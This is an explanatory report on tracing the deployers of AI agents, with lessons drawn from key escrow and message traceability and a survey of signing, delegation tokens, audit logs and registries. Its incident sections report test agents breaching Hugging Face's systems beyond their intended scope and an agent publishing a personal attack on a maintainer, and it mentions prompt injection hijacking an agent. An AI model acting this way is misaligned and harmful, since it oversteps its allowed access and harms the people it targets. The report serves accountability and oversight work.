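# Identifying who deploys AI agents: lessons from key escrow and message traceability

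## Why the deployer of an AI agent can be hard to find

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, with limited human supervision. Its deployer is the person or organisation that puts it to work. Agents browse websites, write and run code, send messages and open accounts, and others may learn nothing about the deployer from those accounts. When an agent causes harm, the victim usually has to identify the deployer from the harm itself and some technical traces of it.

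One proposed remedy is the agent identifier, a code or credential that identifies an agent and links to information about it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "traceable identity" among its principles for agents. Under that principle, unique and verifiable identifiers would let others check whom they are dealing with, attribute an agent's actions afterwards, and intervene when it malfunctions. Since the 1990s, governments have made comparable demands concerning encrypted communication, first for copies of the keys and later for the origin of messages. The disputes that followed are the closest available evidence of how such schemes work in practice.

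### Two cases from 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent system ran the entire attack. Using more than 17,000 recorded events, Hugging Face's staff could reconstruct what the agents did and which credentials they touched. But the staff could not identify the model behind the agents, or tell whether a commercial provider hosted it or the attacker was running an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public so that anyone with the hardware can run it. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

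The deployer was OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not know this either. Its researchers had been testing the hacking skills of several models, and between 11 and 13 July agents from those tests compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data.

OpenAI later described in a technical report how its staff recognised the incident as their own. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity from an evaluation run, but nobody yet connected it with the breach. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account at a third company, which the agents had been using for storage. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same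 third-party account and the hostname of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face's evidence contained a pointer to OpenAI, but nothing that worked as a signature, and the match came only when the two companies compared their findings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stressed the other half of the problem, that OpenAI took a week to learn what its own agents had done. With an identifier naming OpenAI, Hugging Face would have known whom to call. But these agents were running in an internal test and were not supposed to be on the public internet, so probably no one would have thought to give them one.

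The Hugging Face case was also easy because the deployer was a large company that admitted responsibility. Scott Shambaugh did not know who had deployed the agent that targeted him in February 2026. Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python, had turned down a code contribution from an account named MJ Rathbun on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent was running the account using OpenClaw, software that people can set up on their own machines. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. While nobody had claimed the agent, Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that one person could now run a hundred such agents with "zero traceability".

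The operator came forward anonymously some days later. Shambaugh shared the operator's explanation in a later post, which the AI Incident Database reprinted as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched it among models from several providers so that no single company saw all of its activity. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the operator then deleted the virtual machine and the server, which presumably destroyed a good deal of evidence.

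Shambaugh wrote that he had found clues to the operator's location and demographic but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt. The case shows that a deployer can stay hidden from a volunteer with a blog, but it doesn't show what a court could have obtained from GitHub, the company renting out the server, or the model providers.

### Four questions that run together

"Who was behind it?" can mean at least four things, and the evidence that settles one of them may be useless for another.

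**Was it an agent?** Hugging Face could tell within days whether an agent was responsible, from thousands of actions spread over many short-lived computing environments. For MJ Rathbun, the best evidence is the activity data Shambaugh published in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his site, The Shamblog. The account was active at regular intervals for 59 hours without a break, which no human would be, and the attack appeared eight hours in. This pattern is better evidence that software operated the account than that software chose the target. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, thought the post looked like something an OpenClaw agent might produce unprompted, but added that an owner could just as easily have told it to. Shambaugh later put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that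 a human was posing as an AI. An identifier would not change the first two estimates much. It could point to the deployer, but the deployer's logs would be needed to establish what the deployer told the agent to do.

An account name is a poor guide to which agent acted. Forlini reported that METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that analysed the OpenAI incident, found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, of which some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. By contrast, the single name MJ Rathbun covered a changing set of models and a personality file that the agent could rewrite. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that telling agents apart is harder than telling people apart, because agents have no bodies and can copy themselves, merge and vanish. They distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick"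 identification, which sorts agents into lasting units with coherent goals.

Thin identification is enough to find a deployer. Investigators could establish that OpenAI was running all 700 agents without working out which agent was responsible. Thin identification still requires telling agents apart to some degree, because otherwise, as Arbel and colleagues point out, one agent's act may be attributed to another agent's principal.

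*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem of finding who deployed an agent "agent attribution" and treats it as a security problem in its own right. An answer can be partial. Before the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun appeared, Shambaugh asked any claimant to prove ownership by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts, and said they could do so anonymously. Passing that test would have shown that the claimant controlled the agent, but not who they legally were. Establishing that requires identity binding, which means checking a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. Most of the controversy over agent identifiers concerns this step.

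**Who is legally responsible?** By 21 July it was public knowledge whose agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, The Record still expected questions about liability and could not say whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had said he saw no malicious intent. Arbel and colleagues also treat identification as a first step, and leave open whether the law should then hold any human liable.

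A lookup can also return a valid name that belongs to the wrong party. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a national identity layer for agents in China, warns of the "straw principal", a real, identifiable person who is on record as standing behind an agent but is not the party actually responsible.

### What each party's records could reveal

An AI agent involves three roles, and one organisation can hold all of them. The developer builds the underlying AI model, the deployer puts the agent into use, and the principal is the legal person on whose behalf the agent acts. Suppose a furniture shop hires a marketing firm, which uses a large AI company's model to set up an agent that answers the shop's customers. The AI company is the developer, the marketing firm is the deployer and the shop is the principal. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was all three. In the MJ Rathbun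 case, several companies were developers, and the anonymous operator was the deployer and, as far as anyone can tell, also the principal.

Each of them keeps different records, and so does the receiving service, meaning the website, company or system that the agent contacts.

| Party | What its records can show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving service | The agent's actions, the accounts and network addresses it used, the times | The model, the session and the customer behind it |
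| Developer, or another company that hosts the model | The text and time of each call to the model, and the customer account that made it | What the agent did elsewhere, and any work it did on a rival's model |
| Deployer | Instructions, settings, tools, often a full activity log | Anything the deployer failed to log or chose to delete |
| Principal | Contracts and instructions that authorised the work | Usually the technical detail, sometimes any knowledge that an agent was involved |

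Most investigations would stall at the first two rows of the table. The victim can see the agent's behaviour but not the model calls behind it, while the company hosting the model can see the calls but not their effects. Chocron and colleagues call this mismatch an observability gap. The company also can't easily find the right session among the huge number of simultaneous ones, because an outside complaint doesn't include a session number. Rotating among providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, makes the search harder because each company sees only a fragment of the activity. If the deployer runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the second row is empty, and Chocron and colleagues' tracing method does not cover that case.

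The deployer is harder still to trace when an agent enlists other agents. Authority then passes from a person to an agent and on to the agents it enlists, in a sequence called a delegation chain, and each link may sit with a different company. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, an account of a workshop held by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that participants worried about a "traceability crisis" because present logging practice relies on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind every online action. This was a forecast from a discussion, so it should carry less weight than the two incidents.

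Chocron and colleagues concede that agents are not inherently more anonymous than humans. Investigators can already combine platform records, payment trails and court orders to trace a single incident to its source. But each inquiry needs its own permissions and experts, so investigators cannot repeat this at the rate at which agents may generate incidents. Their argument for identifiers therefore rests on speed and volume. This claim is weaker than calling agents "untraceable", as Shambaugh called the one that attacked him, but it is much easier to defend.

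### What governments asked of encryption

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Each phone generates a pair of keys, shares one and stores the other only on the device. The sender's app uses the recipient's shared key when encrypting the message, and the recipient's phone decrypts it with the stored key. The company that delivers the message cannot read it. The company can generally still see which account contacted another and when, so a warrant served on it may produce those records but not the contents of the messages.

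Key escrow means storing copies of decryption keys with a third party so that authorities can obtain them. The device or program deposits a copy when it creates the key, or the manufacturer deposits one before sale. An official with legal authority then takes an intercepted message to the third party, receives the key and reads the message. Nobody knows in advance whose messages a court will want, so the store has to cover every user from the start.

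Lawful access is the wider demand that providers be able to hand over readable data when legally ordered to. Key escrow is one way to meet this demand. A provider could also keep the keys itself, or send one suspect a modified version of its software. Supporters argue that courts have long been able to authorise opening letters and tapping telephones, and that they lose this power if a warrant yields only encrypted text. Opponents reply that engineers cannot build a means of access that only people with warrants can use.

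A traceability mandate legally requires a messaging service to be able to identify who first sent a message. Investigators already have the content, perhaps a false rumour that started a riot, because someone who received it showed it to the police. They want to know who sent it first. The service can tell them only if it has kept some record of messages in advance, such as a digital fingerprint of each one stored with the account that first sent it. In principle the text can stay encrypted, though critics doubt that such a system keeps conversations private.

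The main events run as follows:

- April 1993: the US government announces the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones with keys held in escrow.
- October 1994: Congress requires telephone carriers to build in the capacity for wiretaps, but does not require them to decrypt what customers have encrypted with keys that the carrier lacks.
- January 2000: the US government relaxes its export controls on encryption products.
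- February 2016: a US court orders Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The government drops the case in March after finding another way in.
- April 2016: WhatsApp completes the introduction of end-to-end encryption for its users.
- November 2016: the UK's Investigatory Powers Act becomes law, with powers to make companies maintain technical means of access.
- December 2018: Australia passes a law under which authorities can require companies to build new capabilities to assist them.
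- February 2021: India issues a rule that large messaging services must be able to identify the first originator of a message.
- February 2024: the European Court of Human Rights rules against Russia over a requirement to decrypt messages on the Telegram service.
- February 2025: Apple withdraws its strongest cloud encryption option from the UK after reports of a secret government order.
- February to August 2026: MJ Rathbun attacks Shambaugh, OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* appears with its principle of traceable identity.

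### The comparison to be tested

Key escrow exposes the content of a message, while a traceability mandate exposes its origin. An agent identifier has a similar aim to the traceability mandate. Hugging Face already had its 17,000 events and Shambaugh already had the post about him, but they wanted to know where this content came from.

Some proposals would give each agent a sealed identity, a pseudonym whose link to a legal person is held by a third party that may disclose it, or "unmask" the person, only under set conditions. A store of these links would closely resemble key escrow. Somebody has to build it before any crime takes place, fill it with records about deployers who will mostly do nothing wrong, and open it for legal orders while keeping everyone else out. The history of key escrow is therefore better evidence on what it takes to keep such a store secure, while that of traceability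 mandates is better evidence on whether a trace ends at the right person. Both histories bear on how people with something to hide get around the rules, and on what happens when the records are in one country and the victim is in another.

The analogy is imperfect. A thief can read messages with an escrowed key but learns a name from a sealed identity. Learning the name may do less harm than reading messages or, if it belongs to a dissident, more. A traceability mandate applies to a company that carries every message on its own network, but no company carries every agent's traffic. A government that wanted the same power over agents would first have to decide who must comply.

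## How an agent can show who stands behind it

Proposals for agent identifiers differ over who should store the names and who may look them up, but most use the same technical parts. The agent's software signs what it sends and presents a token listing what someone has permitted the agent to do. Somebody also keeps a log that is hard to alter. None of these parts contains a person's name unless somebody has checked the name and added it.

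### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

The idea of an ID for each running agent comes from *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which uses aviation as its model. Every Boeing 747 has its own tail number, which a regulator can use to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. An AI system's ID would likewise combine a unique string of characters, called the identifier, with any information attached to it or linked from it, called attributes. These could include test results, past incidents and other agents that the agent has created.

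The identifier refers to an instance, which is roughly a single chat session with one user and one history. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if their users gave them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them. Existing labels are too coarse to tell them apart. A user account distinguishes one customer from another, but not the several agents one customer may run. An API token, a code that a program uses to access an online service, usually identifies a user or device only to that service. An attacker can also copy the name a program gives for itself.

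Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, developed the idea by separating an agent's identifier, which they call an agent ID, from the processes that supply its information. They split identity binding into two steps, authenticating the legal person and then linking that person to the agent. Certification means making, verifying and, if necessary, revoking claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, what data it collects or how much it may do without approval. The agent ID distinguishes one instance of an agent from others and holds or links to the certificates.

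An agent can have any of these without the others. A certificate could establish that an agent cannot spend more than $100, but not link the agent to any person. A binding could link an agent to a well-known company without showing whether the agent is safe.

Chan and colleagues compare identity binding with the licence plates and registries that connect cars to drivers. They stress that an identity can be linked to an agent without being made public. Access might be limited to authorised parties, or the agent might reveal only that a real person is accountable for it. They also think binding is useful when the person it identifies is only partly to blame. If an employee's agent does damage, the manager who reviewed the agent's work and the company may share responsibility, but knowing who the employee is gives an investigator a place to start.

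Authentication is often the weak point. Banks have to check who their customers are, but many online services require only an account, and even a firm link between an agent and such an account leads only to a pseudonym. China's identity codes for agents are one attempt to link agents to legal persons on a national scale.

According to the 2024 paper, a service can rely on an ID only if the ID arrived unaltered, its claimed author issued it, and it belongs to the agent presenting it. The service must also trust the author. Cryptography offers defences against an attacker who changes an ID in transit, invents one and attributes it to a reputable company, or attaches a genuine ID to a different agent, but it cannot establish whether the author is trustworthy. Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact real people, and wanted services to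 continue admitting agents without IDs.

### Signing a web request

When a program requests a web page it usually sends a line of text naming itself, and nothing stops a fraudster's program from sending the name of Google's. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a form of identification that a stranger cannot simply copy. Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies' sites, and Major at Google. Their protocol is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Applied to an AI agent, it works like this:

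1. The agent provider, a company that runs agents for its customers, generates a pair of keys. These are two long numbers with a mathematical relation between them. The private key can produce signatures, while the public key can only check them.
2. The provider keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
3. When the agent sends a request, its software feeds chosen parts of the request, for instance the address of the receiving service and the time, into a formula together with the private key. The result is the signature. The software attaches it to the request, along with a line called Signature-Agent that points to the key directory.
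4. The receiving service fetches the public key and checks the signature against the request.

The provider computes *s* = Sign(private key, *m*), where *m* is the signed parts of the request. The service then computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and nobody has changed *m* since. Producing a valid signature without the private key would take far more computation than anyone has available.

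A successful check shows that the sender could use a private key whose public counterpart appears on a particular website. The receiving service can then tell a known provider's agents from impostors and block one provider without blocking the rest. If the service stores the signed request, it also has evidence that it could not have forged.

When Meunier and Major write that servers will be able to verify the identity of automated clients "with confidence", the identity they mean is that of a key and a website. Anyone can buy a web address and publish a key there, so a fraudster's signature will pass the check just as Google's does. A provider might also sign for all its customers with one key, in which case the signature doesn't show which customer's agent made the request. The software can also sign only parts of a request. If it signs just the address and the time, the signature is no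 evidence of what the agent ordered.

A companion proposal, the IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let signers publish a "card" stating their identity, purpose and expected rate of requests along with their keys. A website could use the card to find out whom to email about a misbehaving program. But the signer writes the card, so the receiving service needs another reason to believe it.

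A signature also doesn't show whether the agent had permission. Heather Flanagan, a consultant on digital identity, writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that knowing which software made a request tells her "remarkably little" about whether a service should allow it. Someone who steals a private key, for example, can use it to produce valid signatures.

Some designs also include a form of certification. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity tied to verifiable claims, such as a signature of the code and model it is currently running. The system would recheck those claims at every critical operation, so an operator could notice that someone had altered an agent and block it. This would help an investigator less, because it provides better evidence of which software acted but no evidence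 of who deployed it.

### A token for what the agent may do

The easiest way to let an agent act for you is to give it your password. People commonly do this, according to *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agent then looks exactly like its user to the service. An API key is not much better, since it works for anyone who has a copy, and keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

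A more careful arrangement uses a delegation token, a short block of signed data describing what the user permits the agent to do. Most designs build on OAuth, the standard that lets one app use your account at another without learning your password. The user signs in to an authorisation server, which might belong to an employer or to the service itself, and approves the agent's request. The server then signs and issues the token. The agent presents it whenever it contacts the service, and the service checks the server's signature, the expiry time and whether the permission covers the action.

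Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give a sample token for an agent that manages somebody's calendar. Kühlewind works at the telecoms company Ericsson and Birkholz at Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute. The names are placeholders, but the structure is typical:

| Field | Content in the sample | What it tells the receiving service |
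|---|---|---|
| Issuer | authz.example | Which server granted the permission |
| Subject | agent-42 | Which agent may use it |
| Audience | calendar.service | Which service should accept it |
| Delegation chain | user-123, agent-42 | For whom the agent is acting |
| Scope | calendar.write | What the agent may do |
| Expiry | 11:00 UTC, 14 May 2026 | When the permission ends |
| Trace identifier | trace-abc | Which other records belong to the same job |

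A valid token is evidence that the server granted agent-42 this permission, on the user's behalf, until eleven o'clock. If the agent tries to read the user's email instead, the service can refuse. The service would have no grounds to refuse if the request carried only a signature.

The token, however, identifies the user as "user-123", which is an account label. Whether that label can be traced to a legal person depends on the records the authorisation server holds for the account, which may include an employee's full personnel record or only an email address.

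Another gap is that most tokens of this kind are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Tying the token to a key fixes this, because the agent must then also prove with a signature that it has the key. NIST recommends this in its post, and in September NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

The hardest thing to tell from a token is whether the user wanted what the agent did. Kühlewind and Birkholz imagine a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's, and every permission along the way might have been valid. Narrower permissions help somewhat. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can limit a token to, for example, one payment of a stated amount. But an agent with narrower permissions has to ask for new ones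 more often, and NIST warns that users who face constant requests start to click "allow" out of habit. Their approval is then weak evidence that they knew what they were approving.

A token can also work without identifying anyone. As Flanagan points out, a service can establish that an agent has authority for an action without knowing who granted it. The shop needs to know that the payment is good, but for most orders it doesn't need the customer's legal name. So even well-made tokens may not help a service find an agent's deployer.

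A more mundane problem with delegation chains is that much of the web does not use these tokens. When Kühlewind circulated a plan for the IETF to standardise audit records for agents, an engineer named Sweeney replied on a mailing list, asking for guidance on chains in which one step relies on cookies or an API key. The next service may then receive a working login with no chain attached.

### A record that is hard to rewrite

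A token shows only what an agent was allowed to do, so an investigator also needs a record of what it did. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four kinds of record. Interaction records contain the user's instructions and approvals. Action records describe what the agent did at a service, such as creating a calendar entry. Delegation records show who passed which authority to whom, and authorisation transition records show when permissions changed. The user's software, the agent and the receiving service each record their own side, and every record includes the same trace identifier, so an auditor can put them in order.

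Their sample records, though meant as separate illustrations of the format, show why this is useful. In one, agent-42 creates a calendar event at 10:00. In another from the same trace, the user approves permission to write to the calendar at 10:02. In a real case, an auditor would need both records to notice that the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before the approval, and would then want to know how it did so. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an earlier permission.

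All this is worthless if the deployer can edit the log after something goes wrong. A common protection uses a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The log's software computes each new hash from the new record and the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Here *r*ₙ is the new record, *h*ₙ₋₁ the previous hash and H the hash function. Changing an old record changes its hash and every later hash, so anyone who has kept a recent hash can detect the change. Many working systems use a branching version, which makes it quicker to check a single record. Engineers call such a log tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof because its owner can still alter it, but the alteration will show.

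Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that a separate organisation run the log and issue a receipt for each record, so the agent's operator cannot later deny that the record existed in that form at that time. They pair this with attestation, which is evidence of what software was running, and in what configuration, when the system made the record. They also allow a cheaper arrangement in which each agent's operator stores its own records and exchanges copies with the operators of the agents it deals with. They acknowledge that this requires more trust in the operators.

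Neither the receipt nor the hash guarantees that a record is true. If a deployer registers a false account of an agent's instructions, the log will preserve it. Comparing the deployer's record with the receiving service's own may expose false claims about what happened at the service, but not about the instructions, which the service never saw. Kühlewind and Birkholz list other cases that their architecture does not solve, including a service that refuses to record what happened and collusion among all the operators.

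A deployer may also keep no log, or may delete the evidence, as MJ Rathbun's operator reportedly did. Receipts held elsewhere would survive a deletion, but the deployer would have to sign up for them in advance.

Audit records are also unusually revealing. Someone watching ordinary web traffic might learn that a person visited several airlines' websites. Flanagan contrasts this with an agent's instructions to find a flight that suits the traveller's medical condition, costs less than a certain sum and gets the traveller to a job interview without the employer finding out. The log can store only a hash of the text, but the entry still shows that an interaction took place at a certain time. The trace identifier is a further problem because the services an agent visits can use it, as an auditor can, to link a person's activities. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifiers so that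 only chosen auditors can read them, or giving each service a different pseudonym for the same agent.

### Tracing a fraudulent order

Suppose an online shop accepts an order for four laptops from an AI agent and sends them to a parcel locker. Ten days later, the bank reverses the payment because the cardholder never made the purchase. Suppose also that everyone has adopted the technology described above, so the agent signed its request, presented a token and left audit records. An investigator wants to know who was behind the order.

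The search starts with the shop's record. Its server has stored the order, the signature, the time and a label for the key. The investigator checks the signature again, and it verifies with a public key from an agent provider's website. If the provider has since replaced its keys, the investigator needs the old public key, either from a copy the shop kept or from the provider. Otherwise the check takes minutes and requires nobody's permission. It identifies the agent provider, which is very likely not the party that wanted the laptops.

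The next record is in the provider's logs, where an entry connects the signed request to a session and the session to a customer account. An ordinary complaint contains no session number, but here the shop can quote the signature and the trace identifier, so the provider can find that one request among millions. This is probably the most useful thing signing would do for an investigator. It works only if the provider logs individual requests and keeps the logs for longer than it takes a cardholder to notice a strange payment.

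Finding the right session may still leave several possible users. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a single agent can act for many users at once. The investigator then needs the delegation token. The shop received it with the order, and its issuer should have a record of it. Suppose the token lists the user as "user-123", and this matches one of the provider's accounts.

The provider also holds the account record, which might consist of an email address, some login times and network addresses, and payment card details. If the provider or a specialist firm it hired checked the customer's identity when the account was opened, one of them has a legal name on file. Otherwise, the investigator has to go to the bank that issued the card, since banks must verify their customers' identities. The account may also belong to a business. If a marketing firm runs agents for a furniture shop,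 the provider's files would list the marketing firm, and the investigator would need that firm's contracts and staff logins to identify the client and employee involved.

The shop, the provider, the token's issuer and a bank or identity-checking firm each hold part of the information that identifies who is behind the agent. The shop can examine its part immediately. The others owe their customers confidentiality and may well insist on a court order before disclosing theirs.

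The investigator has now identified a legal person, the account holder. At least three explanations are still possible, and the signature would be valid in each. The account holder may have told the agent to buy laptops with a stolen card number. Somebody else may have taken over the account. Or the account holder may have given the agent an innocent shopping task, and hidden instructions on a web page diverted it, an attack known as prompt injection.

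Other records can help show which explanation is true. The authorisation server's records can show when the user approved purchases, up to what amount, and from which device. The provider, or the independent organisation that stores its audit records, may have the instructions that the agent received. If the instructions include the stolen card number and the address of the parcel locker, it becomes hard to believe that the task was innocent shopping. A hijacked account is harder to rule out, because the log would record the hijacker's instructions under the account holder's label.

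### Where the standards stood in late 2026

Request signing is the furthest along of the parts in this example. An IETF working group has adopted Meunier and Major's draft and intends it to become a standard. The group's first version is dated 1 September 2026, although the group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April, according to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal website. Cloudflare already verifies the signatures. As of May, the group was still discussing the proposed card on which signers describe themselves.

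Several IETF groups work on delegation. One maintains OAuth, and another, WIMSE, works on identities for software that runs across several organisations' systems. The two held a joint session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan's account of the meeting describes a discussion of what an OAuth client identifier identifies. People have not always been precise about whether it means a piece of software or one running copy of it. The answer determines whether an investigator learns which product placed the order or which customer's agent did. Chan and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2024 when they attached IDs to instances.

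Work on audit records has had a more difficult start. In May 2026 Kühlewind, Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft asked the IETF for a session aimed at forming a new working group. Their proposal, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), explains that existing logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what happens, but organisations have no common way to connect a user's intent, the delegation chain, the permissions and the resulting actions. The proposers wanted to build on OAuth and other existing protocols, and thought the main thing missing was a shared format for the records.

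The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a revised architecture in September, and the session took place at the November meeting. It was a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF uses to find out whether there is enough interest and agreement to justify further work. The September architecture is still Kühlewind and Birkholz's own document and has no formal standing at the IETF. Much of it lists specifications that somebody would have to write.

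NIST publishes guidance that many organisations follow, though it does not write internet protocols. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre issued a concept paper for a possible project on agents, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper consists largely of questions, including how to bind an agent's identity to a human's, how to make logs tamper-proof, and how to ensure that people cannot later deny having authorised an agent's action. The centre proposed to answer them by applying existing standards, such as OAuth, and demonstrating the result in a laboratory with commercial products.

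The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has published a summary of the comments and, as NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, explains, now takes further ones on a rolling basis. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses where the concept paper had AI.)

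In August NIST drew on the comments for its post about passwords and API keys. It reported broad agreement among businesses and identity vendors that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. The demonstration project was still being planned when Galluzzo spoke about it on 10 November.

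Booth and colleagues began with agents inside an enterprise, where one organisation has greater control over both the agents and the systems they use. They left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. That is a sensible place to start, since an employer already knows who its staff are and can make them use the tools it provides. But the laptop order and MJ Rathbun's code contribution both came from external agents. In its August post, NIST conceded that consumers' agents are the harder problem, because a business has little or no control over their identities and may not even be able to tell an agent from a human. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user in such cases. NIST described that work as in its early phases.

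## The case for registering every agent to a named owner

Those standards are voluntary. A deployer who prefers to stay unknown can leave requests unsigned and keep no log, and most services will still answer. Supporters of registration want to remove that choice by requiring deployers to enter each agent in a registry before it does anything in public. The registry would issue the agent's identifier and record who deploys it.

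A government could require registration directly, by making it an offence to run an unregistered agent. It could also leave unregistered agents legal but let services refuse them, which would be nearly as strong if everybody needed those services. Chinese officials are moving towards a direct rule, while a bill in the US Senate relies on restricting access to services.

### Liability, care and number plates

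The simplest argument for a registry is that victims can only sue someone with a name and an address. Scott Shambaugh had plenty of evidence about the agent that attacked him, but no one to sue. Police with court orders might have identified the deployer, but slowly and at some expense. With a registry, the expensive part of the search happens once, when the deployer signs up, and any later victim can use the result.

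Supporters also expect deployers to be more careful if victims can find them. Suppose a business can spend $300 on testing its agent, and the test cuts the chance of a $10,000 loss to some stranger from 10% to 2%. The test saves strangers $800 on average, so it is worth doing. A deployer that always has to pay for the damage will run it. But if victims find the deployer only a quarter of the time, the test saves the deployer just $200 on average, and a deployer that thinks only of its own costs will skip it. In general, such a deployer runs the test if

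*c* < *q* × Δ*p* × *L*

where *c* is the cost of the test, Δ*p* the reduction in the chance of harm, *L* the loss, and *q* the probability that the victim finds the deployer and collects. In the example, *q* has to exceed 37.5%. Registration is an attempt to raise *q*.

In theory, courts could instead raise *L* by making the few deployers they catch pay four times the damage. But a hobbyist with a rented server can't pay four times a large loss, and may not be able to pay even the loss itself. Most countries address this problem for cars by requiring insurance as well as a number plate. Neither the Chinese government's explanation of its standards nor the published draft of the Senate bill includes a similar requirement, so either kind of registry could identify a deployer who can't compensate the victim.

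Comparing agents to cars makes registration seem ordinary. A car gets a number plate before it goes on the road. Any bystander can read the plate, but in many places only the police and a few others can look up the registered keeper, and the authorities can withdraw a dangerous car's registration. Millions of people accept this without feeling accused of anything.

Bank accounts may be the better model for commercial agents. The bank, not the state, must check a customer's identity before opening an account. The bank keeps the name on file, and people who receive a payment don't need to see the customer's passport. Companies that run agents for paying customers could check and record identities in the same way, and they already hold much of the information.

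Politicians and companies that favour identifiers make similar arguments. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, wants to know what agents are, what they can access and "who is responsible for them". Jared Sine of GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, calls identity and accountability "foundational" once agents buy and sell for people. Both statements appear in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office.

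Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, wants a common identity system for a different reason. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Cossa worries that agencies now give an agent everything it needs to work independently, which disrupts a security model based on giving each user as little access as possible. Cossa conceded that the government doesn't yet have a common identity system across its own agencies.

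Both comparisons depend on someone noticing when registration is missing. A police officer can see that a car has no plate, and a bank clerk knows when a customer hasn't shown a passport, but a website often can't tell that its visitor is an agent. A registry therefore needs either services that can recognise agents or rewards for deployers who register. The Chinese and American proposals both rely on rewards.

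### China's identity codes

On 26 June 2026 China's standards authorities released a seven-document series, *Artificial Intelligence — Agent Interconnection*, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. State television's report of the release stressed lower development costs and quicker product launches, according to *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026). Agents from different Chinese companies can't easily find, recognise or work with each other. The series gives them a common way to do so, and the rest of it relies on the part that covers identity.

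The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026) explains the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone applies to register an agent with an identity registration service provider, the scheme's equivalent of a vehicle licensing office.
2. The registration provider verifies the agent. Only then does it open an account.
3. It allocates an identity code from a central, hierarchical system. Each code belongs to one agent and no other.
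4. It issues credentials, which the agent uses to prove that the code is its own.
5. Before two agents work together, each checks the other's identity, and the credentials help decide what each may do.
6. The registration provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration.

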